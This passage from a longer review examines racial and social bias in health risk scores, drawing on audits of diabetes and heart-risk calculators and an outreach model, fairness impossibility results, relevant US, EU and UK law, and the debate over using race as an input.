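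In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) tested two cost models from their employer, the actuarial firm Milliman, on 135,247 Black Medicare members and the same number of white members of similar ages. They found little difference in illness between Black and white members with high scores. In the top 3% of one model's scores, Black members averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and white members averaged 21.7. The other model's figures for the two groups were almost identical. Rode and Leida attribute these results to the models' design, which ignores a person's past costs and makes little use of procedure records.

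Rode and Leida's figures suggest another explanation. Black members in their sample cost $978 a month and white members $915, although the two groups had almost the same number of recorded conditions. A model that predicts cost will underrate a group's illness only if less is spent on that group. The test also counted only conditions that appeared in insurance claims, so it would miss any difference in undiagnosed illness, as they acknowledge.

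Still, independent work supports leaving out past costs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used artificial data that the 2019 researchers had released to imitate the hospital's records. They trained two models to predict medical costs, one on patients' current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the other on current health alone. The second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients.

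Adding past spending to a model that predicts medical costs can improve its cost predictions while making it worse at finding illness. If two people have the same diagnoses but one cost twice as much last year, that person will probably cost more next year too, partly because they find it easier to get care. Their higher spending is little evidence of which of the two is sicker. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* advises organisations to worry about the label and not about the inputs. That seems right as a first priority, but an organisation that has only a cost label can still limit the damage by choosing its inputs carefully.

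### When saving money is the aim

Cost has advantages as a label. Insurers already hold the data, and illness has no single agreed measure. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Some programmes also exist largely to save money. In the example above, if the programme cut everybody's costs by 10%, it would save $750 on a patient in A with three conditions and $562.50 on an equally ill patient in B. An insurer that chose the first patient for this reason would be putting savings ahead of need rather than mistaking cost for illness, and the objection to that is ethical. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that developers who want to predict cost can build a correction for unequal care into the model's objective.

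But a programme cannot necessarily reduce a high cost. A person with haemophilia needs expensive medicine whatever a nurse advises. The case for predicting next year's costs is even weaker when the programme offers lifestyle advice. Someone with slightly raised blood sugar may cost very little for a decade and a great deal after that. A model trained to predict next year's costs would rank them below somebody awaiting a hip replacement, who may have no use for a course on preventing diabetes. An insurer that wanted to save money through lifestyle advice would need to predict costs over many years, and many of its members will have changed insurers by then. Discovery instead uses cost to value the health actions it recommends, though any cost figure can reflect the same gap in spending.

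### Labels that consumer programmes might use

The 2019 audit concerned a programme that offered nurses' time to people who were already ill. *Digital health promotion* (2021), a review, cites the audit as a warning to anyone who uses algorithms to assign health advice, but the review argues by analogy and does not test any such tool. Apart from one real project involving blood tests, the rest of this discussion is also untested reasoning by analogy about what each label would probably miss.

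LexisNexis's health scores are the closest consumer equivalent to the hospital's score, because they predict medical costs from data such as property records. They could therefore have the same fault, even if the broker's data is good. A health plan that buys the scores could check for this by comparing the diagnoses and blood tests of members who have equal scores but belong to different ethnic groups.

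A supermarket that wanted to prevent diabetes would do better to predict diagnoses than medical costs, but doctors miss some cases. If 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods of equal size develop diabetes, and doctors diagnose 80 in the first and 60 in the second, a model that predicted diagnoses perfectly would put the second neighbourhood's risk a quarter lower. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to address this, using an American survey that asks people whether a doctor has ever told them they have diabetes and also tests their blood. A label built from both includes people who don't know they have diabetes.

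For an illness to appear in insurance claims, somebody must also bill for the care. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* describes a diagnosis in claims data as a transaction between a provider and an insurer, and warns that the chance that a disease is coded depends on the quality of the doctor, the hospital's billing and the type of insurance. A label such as "filled a prescription for blood-pressure tablets" would also miss people who couldn't afford the tablets or paid cash for them.

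The *Playbook* also describes a real project in which an organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with diabetes. It planned to predict who had a high HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. The usual approach is to train the model on everyone, in effect counting a missing test as a normal result. The organisation instead trained its model only on people with a test result, then used it to score everyone. But doctors tend to test people they are already worried about, who may differ from the rest, so the organisation planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest scores to check whether the predictions held for them. In early results, the people the model picked out were disproportionately patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods, though the *Playbook* gives no figures.

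Retailers could avoid medical records by using purchases as the label, for instance by predicting who will buy few vegetables next year. But the label would miss whatever people bought elsewhere. If one ethnic group bought more of its vegetables at street markets than others did, its members would seem to have poor diets and would get more needless advice. In the hospital audit the error ran the other way, and the people whom the score underrated missed out on help. A sales label also suits the retailer commercially, because a customer who started buying vegetables elsewhere would count as a failure.

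App engagement is the most convenient label, since the software records every message opened and meal logged, but it is also the furthest from health. A model trained to predict engagement would favour people with free time, a recent phone and fluency in the app's language, and it might rank a healthy enthusiast above a night-shift worker with high blood pressure. The *Playbook* finds a similar fault in clinic software that predicts missed appointments. The clinic wants to know who will choose not to come, but its records also include patients who couldn't get there.

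## What audits of prevention and outreach scores have found

An audit tests a model's data, errors or consequences and reports the results separately for demographic groups. In the best-known audit, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a score for people who were already ill. Other researchers have since audited scores more closely related to lifestyle advice, including the Prediabetes Risk Test and the calculators doctors use to discuss heart risk with healthy patients.

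### How an audit works

Auditors start with the decision the score informs, because it determines which errors matter most. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) give hospital examples in *KAISEN*. For a score used to choose who gets extra support after leaving hospital, they would look first at the cases it misses in each group, because a missed patient goes home without help, while a needless follow-up call mostly wastes staff time. If doctors use a predicted chance of death when talking to families, calibration comes first because the number itself has to be right.

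Which groups an audit can compare depends partly on what was recorded. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Primary Care Health Checks at Assessing Cardiovascular Risks*, a review of British health checks, found that about 7% of participants had no recorded ethnicity. An audit by ethnicity has to leave those people out.

Auditors compare predicted risks with actual outcomes. Suppose a score predicts an average diabetes risk of 10% for both group A and group B, but 8% of group A and 14% of group B develop the disease. Predicted risk divided by observed risk is 1.25 for A and 0.71 for B, so the score overestimated A's risk and underestimated B's.

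Auditors also need the sensitivity and false positive rate at the cut-off the programme uses. Many studies report only how well a score ranks people, which can hide a serious problem. *Effective questionnaire-based prediction models for type 2 diabetes across several ethnicities* (Kokkorakis, Folkertsma and colleagues, 2023) built models from the answers of white participants in UK Biobank, a large British research study, and tested them on five other ethnic groups. The model for new cases ranked someone who would develop diabetes within eight years above someone who wouldn't 87% of the time among white participants, and 82% to 88% of the time in the other groups.

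That is encouraging, but it describes only how well the model ranks people within each group. About 8.2% of the South Asian participants developed diabetes, compared with 2.8% of the white participants. A model could rank people perfectly within both groups and still far underestimate South Asian people's risk, leaving many of them below a shared cut-off. Kokkorakis and colleagues also excluded anyone whose blood results suggested undiagnosed diabetes, although a screening questionnaire ought to find these people.

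Each figure in an audit needs a margin of error, and auditors should test combinations of groups, such as Black women or older people on low incomes. *Fairness Gaps Persist in Clinical AI Metrics*, a trade-press summary of a 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*, notes more generally that no single measure is enough to judge whether a clinical model is fair.

### The Prediabetes Risk Test

The Prediabetes Risk Test is the audited score closest to consumer advice. In *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023) tested it alongside two models that predict future diabetes, the Framingham Offspring Risk Score and the ARIC model. They used data from a national health survey that includes physical examinations and blood samples. The data came from 9,987 adults surveyed between 1999 and 2010 who had no diabetes diagnosis, of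 whom 8,674 were white and 1,313 were Black.

Because the survey did not follow participants to see who developed diabetes, the researchers compared the average predicted risk for each race with national statistics on new cases over the next eight or nine years. Using data from the first survey, for example, the Framingham score predicted that 7% of white adults and 6% of Black adults would develop diabetes within eight years. The national figures were 5% and 8%, so the score wrongly ranked white adults as the higher-risk group.

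The table gives predicted risk divided by observed risk. The Framingham row comes from the rounded figures for that first survey, and the other rows are averages over all the surveys.

| Score | White adults | Black adults |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham | about 1.4 | about 0.75 |
| ARIC | 2.31 | 1.22 |
| Prediabetes Risk Test | 9.51 | 5.05 |

The questionnaire in the last row doesn't produce a percentage, so Cronjé and colleagues used the share of people who scored 5 or more, which was about half of all adults. The questionnaire screens for prediabetes as well as diabetes, and far more people have prediabetes than develop diabetes in eight years. A ratio well above 1 is therefore expected, and 9.51 doesn't mean that the questionnaire overstated anyone's risk ninefold.

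The difference between the groups is more informative. If 5% of white adults and 8% of Black adults developed diabetes, as in the first period, ratios of 9.51 and 5.05 would mean that roughly 48% of white adults and 40% of Black adults got a high score. Black adults would then be referred less often even though they developed diabetes more often. The harm may be modest in absolute terms, because a test that selects half the population probably misses few people who already have diabetes, and Cronjé and colleagues describe it as apparently very sensitive. It also sends many healthy people for blood tests. Cronjé and colleagues consider underestimating risk more dangerous than overestimating it, because a high score usually leads to lifestyle advice rather than a drug.

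The researchers suggest that the gap arises because the scores consist almost entirely of inherited risk and bodily measurements. Black participants had less education on average, and the researchers think that such disadvantages, along with poorer access to care, raise the risk of diabetes in ways that weight and blood pressure don't capture. They recommend adding questions about education and social circumstances but did not test whether this would help.

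Age may also explain part of the gap. Black participants were about five or six years younger on average, and older people get more points on the questionnaire. The national rates listed in the study are adjusted for age, meaning they were recalculated as if both groups had the same mix of ages, but the predictions are not. Comparing adjusted rates with unadjusted predictions would make a score seem to underestimate the younger group's risk even if it were accurate at every age. It isn't clear how much of the gap this explains.

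Because the researchers did not follow individuals, they couldn't measure sensitivity or false positive rates by race. They also did not include Asian or Hispanic adults, so they couldn't check whether the questionnaire underestimates Asian Americans' risk, as the form's note about lower weights suggests it might.

### An outreach list at UC Davis

UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital and clinic system, uses a model to choose patients its staff might call. The model estimates each patient's chance of an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit in the next 12 months. Care managers review patients who score 60 or above and decide with each patient's doctor whether to offer help. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) audited the model on 114,311 patients by ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood, ranking neighbourhoods with the Healthy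 Places Index, a Californian measure of living conditions.

The scores underestimated how often Black and Hispanic patients went to hospital relative to white patients, and how often people in the least healthy neighbourhoods did relative to those in the healthiest. The analysis found no such difference between men and women.

The abstract gives the gap for Black patients as 0.129, which a hurried reader could take for 13 percentage points. It is a log odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a log odds ratio of 0.129 means that Black patients' odds of a hospital stay were about 14% higher than those of white patients with the same predicted risk. If 10% of white patients with a certain score went into hospital, about 11.2% of Black patients with that score would have done so. For the least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods,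 the coefficient of 0.178 turns the healthiest quarter's 10% into about 11.7%. (Strictly, these figures apply at a predicted risk of 50%, because the analysis allowed the gap to change with the score.)

The underprediction for Black patients was also relative. The developers trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital or emergency visit, although such visits are uncommon, so its probabilities were much too high for everyone. The predictions for Black patients were therefore slightly closer to the actual rates, but the relative gap still matters because the same cut-off applies to all patients.

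The errors at that cut-off give a different picture. These are the results for unplanned hospital stays.

| Patients | Went to hospital | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 39% | 7.2% |
| Black | 8.9% | 51% | 9.8% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 35% | 5.4% |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 30% | 4.4% |
| Least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods | 6.9% | 46% | 9.8% |
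| Healthiest quarter of neighbourhoods | 3.0% | 27% | 3.8% |

The model understated Black patients' risk relative to white patients', yet it selected a larger share of the Black patients who later went to hospital. This was possible because Black patients had higher risks to begin with, so more of their future cases could score above 60 despite the understatement. The model also understated Hispanic patients' risk relative to white patients', and the list missed more of their future cases. An auditor who checked only calibration would probably have worried most about Black patients rather than Hispanic patients.

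Gupta and colleagues dropped 31,470 patients, more than a fifth of the original total, because information such as ethnicity or address was missing, but they reported no substantive differences between these patients and the rest. The label also shares some of the weakness of medical costs, because it misses people who needed a hospital but couldn't get to one.

UC Davis kept the cut-off at 60, partly because staff could not call many more people, and changed the outreach instead. Some patients had said that other demands on their time made it hard to answer the phone, so staff began calling several times, at different points in the month. Staff also received training in how racism and poverty affect patients' willingness to engage, and a standard text for explaining that a computer model had helped select the patient. These changes are sensible and a lifestyle programme could copy them cheaply,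 but the study measured the model's accuracy, not whether more patients answered or fewer ended up in hospital.

### Heart-risk calculators

Doctors use heart-risk calculators to decide how strongly to recommend preventive treatment. The American Heart Association introduced the current American one, PREVENT, in 2023. It estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, including heart attack, stroke and heart failure, from factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and smoking. Unlike its predecessor, it doesn't use race. About 80% of the people in the data behind it were white, according to *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*.

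Two Californian audits have examined how well the PREVENT calculator works for smaller groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 542,848 members of Kaiser Permanente in Southern California, followed for up to ten years. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Yan, Bacong and colleagues, 2025) covers 361,778 patients of Sutter Health in Northern California. The first paper divides predicted risk by observed risk, so a figure above 1 means that the calculator overstated risk. The second reports how steeply observed risk rose with predicted risk, so a figure below 1 means overstatement.

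| Group | Au and colleagues (above 1 is too high) | Yan and colleagues (below 1 is too high) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| Black | not studied | 1.16 |
| Hispanic | not studied | 1.02 |
| Asian, all groups | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 0.73 |
| Korean | 1.39 | 0.79 |
| Filipino | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| South Asian (Indian in the second study) | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander | 0.86 | not reported separately |

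Both studies found that PREVENT tends to overstate risk for Chinese and Korean patients and is about right for people of Indian or South Asian origin. Their results for Filipino patients differ, but the two measures need not match, since the second depends more on people at the extremes of risk. Both studies also found that PREVENT understated risk for white patients, so a mostly white dataset did not guarantee accuracy for white people elsewhere.

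Suppose these errors affected a programme that invites everyone with a predicted risk of 6% or more. A group of Korean adults with a true risk of 5% would on average get a prediction of about 7% and be invited. A group of Pacific Islanders with a true risk of 6.5% would get about 5.6% and not be invited. American statistics have often combined Asian and Pacific Islander people, as the UC Davis audit did. The Kaiser study included 14 times as many Asian adults as Pacific Islanders, so a combined figure would have shown overstated risk and hidden the understated risk for Pacific Islanders.

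The extended version of PREVENT can add two laboratory results and a measure of deprivation based on the patient's postcode. In the Kaiser data, it lowered the ratio for Asian adults from 1.18 to 0.96, close to the ideal, and the ratio for white adults from 0.84 to 0.63, further from it. The relative gap between the two groups grew slightly. Au and colleagues point out that many people had no results for the extra tests, and that the proportion without them varied by group.

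Missing data may have affected the simpler version too. Smoking status was missing for about 30% of people in the Kaiser study, and the researchers counted them all as non-smokers because most people gave that answer later. Any smokers among them would have had their risk underestimated. At Sutter Health, Yan and colleagues excluded 339,715 of 754,584 otherwise suitable patients because at least one measurement was missing. Nobody knows how PREVENT would have performed for those patients, who may well be the ones who see a doctor least.

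British doctors use the QRISK3 calculator, whose inputs include ethnicity and local deprivation. A 2024 University of Cambridge thesis, *Evaluating and enhancing cardiovascular disease risk prediction with algorithmic fairness*, tested it on UK Biobank participants. QRISK3 performed about equally well across levels of deprivation but noticeably underpredicted risk for South Asians. The thesis proposes correcting the final scores separately by sex and ethnicity. The deprivation result is less certain than the ethnicity result, because other researchers using the same participants found that the share of missed cases varied with deprivation. UK Biobank's volunteers are also healthier and better off than the general population, so both analyses include few of Britain's most deprived people.

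All of these calculators rely on measurements that a retailer wouldn't normally have, so we can learn little from their particular errors about a score built from shopping data. But the problem of pooled groups also applies to such a score, and it could be worse if the retailer had to guess its customers' ethnicity from their surnames.

### Combinations of groups and the limits of small numbers

A score can pass separate checks by race and by sex and still work less well for some combinations of the two. Suppose its sensitivity is 40% for Black women and white men and 60% for Black men and white women, with equal numbers of future cases in all four groups. Sensitivity is then 50% for Black people, white people, women and men, so the gap appears only when an audit compares the four combined groups.

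*FairLogue* (2026) describes a free software toolkit for such checks, which its developers demonstrated on medical records and on computer-generated patients. In *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) then applied the toolkit to records from All of Us, an American research programme that recruits many people whom medical studies tend to leave out. They rebuilt a published model that predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Its sensitivity differed by 1.8 percentage points between races and by 3.2 points between men and women, but by 9.4 points between the best and worst combinations of race and gender.

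The gaps were much larger in the combined groups than in the single checks, but Souligne and Subbian estimated that gaps of about the same size would appear if people belonged to groups at random. Splitting people into four groups makes each group smaller and its figure less reliable, and comparing the best of four with the worst will usually produce a bigger gap than comparing two. A second model, for bleeding in people who take antidepressants, also had larger gaps in the combined groups, but the margins of error overlapped. The data were too sparse to show whether either model is fair to everyone.

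Roy and colleagues created synthetic patients for 16 diseases, with known unfairness, to test how often an audit would detect it. With 1,000 people in each group, their test had a 15% chance of detecting a true gap of five percentage points in error rates. With 8,000, the chance was 73%. The typical group in their own data had only about 300 people. Differences by age averaged 11 points and never reached statistical significance, but the test could not reliably have detected an age gap smaller than about 33 points. Reporting "no significant difference by age" would therefore have been statistically correct but misleading about the model.

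They also tested a tool that tries to determine whether a gap exists because the model relies on a misleading input or because the recorded outcomes contain errors. It gave the right answer in all 144 controlled cases. When the researchers pointed it at the wrong inputs, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model was at fault, and it gave no warning of the failure. All the patients were artificial, so these numbers shouldn't be applied directly to real programmes. The general danger still seems real, because a clean result can mean that there is no gap, that the auditor looked in the wrong place, or that the groups were too small to reveal one.

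Among real patients at UC Davis, the model's sensitivity was 48% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients and 39% for white patients. The 48% figure is uncertain because only 25 of the American Indian and Alaska Native patients had gone to hospital, and the margin of error ran from 28% to 69%.

### Auditing a retailer or an insurer from outside

None of these audits examined a lifestyle programme run by a retailer or an insurer. Researchers could test PREVENT and the Prediabetes Risk Test because their formulas are public and anyone with suitable health data can calculate the scores. The UC Davis team audited its own employer's model. A supermarket's model is usually secret, and the supermarket doesn't hold the medical records needed to check it.

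An outside auditor would need every customer's score, including those below the cut-off, and a record of who received which message. They would also need each person's ethnicity, income or other group characteristic, preferably self-reported, and independent evidence of health, such as a blood test or a later diagnosis. In practice, a company would have to share its scores with a research institute that could match them to health records. An insurer could do more by itself because it holds medical claims, but it often lacks reliable data on ethnicity.

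Without the company's help, researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to share their purchases, their health and the messages they receive, or open test accounts that differ only in neighbourhood or typical shopping and compare the advice. Test accounts can show that a system treats similar customers differently, but not which advice was correct, because there is no real customer whose health the advice could be checked against. A volunteer study would need to be large. By Roy and colleagues' estimates, 500 people in each group would give only a 9% chance of detecting a five-point gap.

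Everyday Health Signals offers tips rather than predictions, so auditors should also ask whether the food it suggests fits the budgets and traditions of different groups.

### Who has to look for discrimination

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that the federal health department funds or runs. A 2024 rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool that a covered organisation uses to support clinical decisions. Since May 2025, covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place.

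The rule covers hospitals such as those run by UC Davis, and insurers that offer Medicare Advantage plans. It doesn't require them to carry out the kind of audit described here, or to publish any audit. The duty to search depends on a tool's inputs, so a score built only from shopping data might fall outside it, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. A supermarket's pharmacy is covered if it takes Medicare or Medicaid payments. The supermarket's loyalty scheme probably isn't, and choosing who gets a voucher for vegetables would be hard to describe as a clinical decision.

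The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for essential public services, including healthcare. An insurer that used a score only to send advice could argue that this use is not on the list. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

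Recommending food to shoppers is not on the list, but a retailer could still come under the high-risk rules because European law can treat software intended to predict or prevent disease as a medical device. Software for general wellbeing is exempt. A supermarket that gave customers a diabetes risk score would therefore face much heavier obligations than one that suggested more vegetables, even if both used the same purchase data to choose whom to contact.

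The EU's rules don't cover Tesco's British customers, but the Equality Act 2010 forbids businesses to discriminate in the services they provide. This includes practices that treat everyone alike but put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Public bodies such as the NHS must also consider equality when they make decisions. A private retailer has no equivalent duty to check in advance, so unless it chooses to run an audit, a customer who suspected unfair treatment would have to bring a claim, probably without having seen the score.

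## Cut-offs, conflicting measures of fairness, and the use of race

An audit produces several figures for each group. When a disease is more common in one group than another, no realistic score can make all of these figures equal across groups, so anyone trying to run a fair programme has to choose which ones should be. That choice depends largely on what happens to the people the programme selects.

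### Three definitions of fairness

Let S be a person's risk score, c the cut-off and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the person falls ill and 0 if not. P(S > c | A) is the probability that a member of group A scores above the cut-off.

Equal selection rates mean that the programme selects the same share of each group:

P(S > c | A) = P(S > c | B)

Equal error rates mean that sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in both groups:

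P(S > c | Y = 1, A) = P(S > c | Y = 1, B)

P(S > c | Y = 0, A) = P(S > c | Y = 0, B)

Calibration within groups means that a score of s corresponds to a risk of s in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) = s

The best-known argument over these definitions concerned COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, answered that defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both claims were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the unequal error rates followed from the similar reoffending rates among high-risk defendants, because 51% of Black defendants in the data reoffended overall,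 compared with 39% of white defendants.

### A calibrated score with unequal errors

The same thing can happen with a diabetes score. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people in group A will develop diabetes, and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. The score gives each person a risk of either 5% or 30%, and the programme invites everyone who scores 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 30% | 200 | 600 |
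| Future cases among them | 60 | 180 |
| People scoring 5% | 800 | 400 |
| Future cases among them | 40 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 15.6% | 52.5% |

The score is calibrated in both groups, since 30% of the high scorers and 5% of the low scorers in each develop diabetes. But it identifies 90% of the future cases in B and only 60% in A, and more than half of the people in B who will stay healthy are also invited. This happens because more people in B are at high risk, so more of them score above the cut-off.

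Chouldechova's proof rests on an equation that links these figures. Let p be the share of a group that will fall ill, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of the selected people who will. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

PPV is 30% in both groups, and the first factor is 0.11 in A and 0.25 in B, so B's false positive rate would be 2.25 times A's even if their sensitivities were equal. For example, inviting fewer people in B until its sensitivity fell to 60% would leave its false positive rate at 35%.

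Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for calibration itself. Instead of choosing a cut-off, they compared average scores. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who will fall ill, and y the average score of those who won't. In a calibrated group the scores add up to the number of cases, so:

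px + (1 − p)y = p

If x and y were the same in both groups, p would have to be the same too, meaning the disease would be equally common in both. The one exception is a perfect score, with x = 1 and y = 0, because the equation then holds for any p. In the diabetes example, x is 20% in A and 27.5% in B. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the disease is nearly equally common in both groups. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the score, so it applies to a doctor's estimates as well as a computer's.

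Equal selection rates also conflict with each of the other two measures, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes in its account of earlier proofs. To invite 400 people from each group, the programme would have to invite 200 people in A who score 5% and turn away 200 people in B who score 30%.

### Whether selection helps or harms

If the invitation leads to a course that works, group A is worse off, because 40 of its 100 future cases are not invited, compared with 20 of the 200 in B. If the invitation stigmatises people, group B is worse off, because the programme invites 420 of its healthy members and only 140 of A's.

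Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a decision "polar" when a high score is clearly good or clearly bad for the person who gets it, such as when it brings a scarce place on a disease-management programme or a child-abuse investigation. A conversation between doctor and patient about a statin is not polar, because both want an accurate estimate. Paulus and Kent argue that fairness between groups is a concern specifically in polar decisions, though inaccurate data can harm a group in any setting. By this reasoning, suggesting a blood test that anyone can have is close to the statin case, while offering a course with limited places is polar.

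*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also ties the choice of measure to the decision. It suggests that equal shares of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a further check, and that calibration matters most when a doctor reads the score and applies a single cut-off. A supermarket that invited people for blood tests would therefore look at sensitivity first, and would also need calibration if its letter quoted a percentage.

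### How the number of places changes who misses out

The programme in the example needs 800 places. Suppose it has only 400, and a more detailed score puts half of the people at 30% in each group at 20% and the other half at 40%. The programme raises its cut-off so that only the people at 40% qualify, 100 in A and 300 in B.

Cutting the number of places from 800 to 400 raises the number of future cases missed from 40 to 60 in A and from 20 to 80 in B. Sensitivity is still lower in A, at 40% against 60%, but most of the missed cases are now in B. Which group seems more worrying therefore depends on whether one compares rates or counts people. The 400 people at 20% risk lost their places because of the budget, not because their risk changed.

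Mistakes in the score also do more harm when a programme has few places, because a person whom the score slightly underrates can then miss out on something valuable. People near the cut-off have little to gain or lose if the programme has room for everyone who would benefit.

### What race adds to a score

American heart medicine has recently moved from a race-aware risk score, which uses a person's race or ethnicity as an input, to a race-blind one, which leaves it out. The older calculator had categories for white, Black and "other" people, and applied white people's figures to the "other" group. This overestimated risk for Asian and Hispanic people, according to *Race and Ethnicity in Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction for Multiethnic Populations*. In March 2026, a new cholesterol guideline replaced that calculator with the race-blind PREVENT. But the guideline still lists South Asian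 and Filipino ancestry among the "risk enhancers" that doctors can consider after calculating the score, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026).

Leaving race out can make a score less accurate. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) tested a score based on age and body mass index on about 18,000 American adults. About 2% of the Asian adults it put at a 1% risk of having diabetes had the disease, compared with just under 1.5% of the white adults it put at a 2% risk. Adding race and ethnicity to the score largely removed these errors, but adding waist size, family history, income, insurance and food security did not.

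The practical gain from using race was small. With a cut-off of 1.5%, the two scores gave the same recommendation to 84% of Asian adults and to at least 93% of each other group. If a screening test cost $100, counting time off work, the race-aware score would be worth about $1.50 per person on average and nearly $8 per Asian adult. Most people whose recommendations changed had risks close to the cut-off, where the benefits and costs of a test are roughly equal.

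The gain from using race was larger when treatment was scarce. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared race-aware and race-blind scores for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. One unit of benefit was the value of treating one person who needs it. At the usual cut-offs, using race added at most 17 units per 10,000 people in any ethnic group. If only the riskiest quarter of people could have statins, using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 for Black patients. These estimates assume that the race-aware scores are correct. If they are, a supermarket with 1,000 places on a diabetes course has more reason to worry about a race-blind score than a doctor who can test anyone.

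### Correcting for poor family-history data

Including race can also help a score allow for differences in data quality between racial groups. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this for colorectal cancer in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using data from 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a relative with the disease (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% against 4.4%), although they were slightly more likely to develop it themselves. A reported family history was associated with 74% higher odds of cancer among white participants but made no difference to the odds among Black participants.

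A race-blind model has to treat "no known family history" as equally reassuring for everyone. The race-adjusted model used a different starting risk for Black participants and gave their family history a different weight. The Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, and the predictions became better calibrated for both groups.

Missing family history probably explains only part of that rise. The new model was barely better at ranking Black participants against each other, so most of the change came from raising their scores as a group. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that Black participants' higher cancer risk also reflects unequal access to screening and care. They expect similar problems in diabetes scores that use family history, as the Prediabetes Risk Test does. By the same argument, a race-aware consumer score could learn that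 a sparse purchase history is weaker evidence of low risk for some groups than for others, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Making a score more accurate can make its error rates less equal across groups, as Chouldechova's equation would suggest. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) predicted whether cancer would return in 4,230 patients after surgery. Adding race improved calibration for Black patients but widened the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Among Asian and Pacific Islander patients, the false positive rate rose from 64% to 82%, while the share of missed cases fell from 10% to under 2%. A patient who feared a missed cancer more than an extra scan would probably accept that trade-off.

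More equal error rates don't necessarily improve anyone's health. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examined a calculator for urinary infections in young children whose developers had replaced race with the length of the fever and any earlier infections. The replacement made sensitivity more equal between Black children and others and changed many children's recommendations, but the estimated overall benefit to patients barely changed.

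### Objections to using race

Race is a social category, and a score that includes it can encourage people to treat it as biological. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023) argues that algorithms have done harm by using race as a stand-in for biological differences. The usual example is an equation that estimates kidney function from a waste product of muscle. In an opinion article for Undark, *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), the physician LaShyra Nolen describes how the equation assumed that Black people had more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed specialist care and transplants. However, Khor and colleagues cite studies in which removing race from the equation made it underestimate Black patients' kidney function.

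In reply, Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues that a prediction doesn't need a causal explanation. If race improves the estimate, leaving it out leads to worse decisions for some patients. This is persuasive when the recorded outcomes are accurate, but if they are biased, adding race can make matters worse, as Coots and colleagues warn. For example, because hospitals spend less on Black patients, adding race to a model that predicts medical costs could lower their scores further. A programme with that problem would do better to start by changing the outcome its model predicts.

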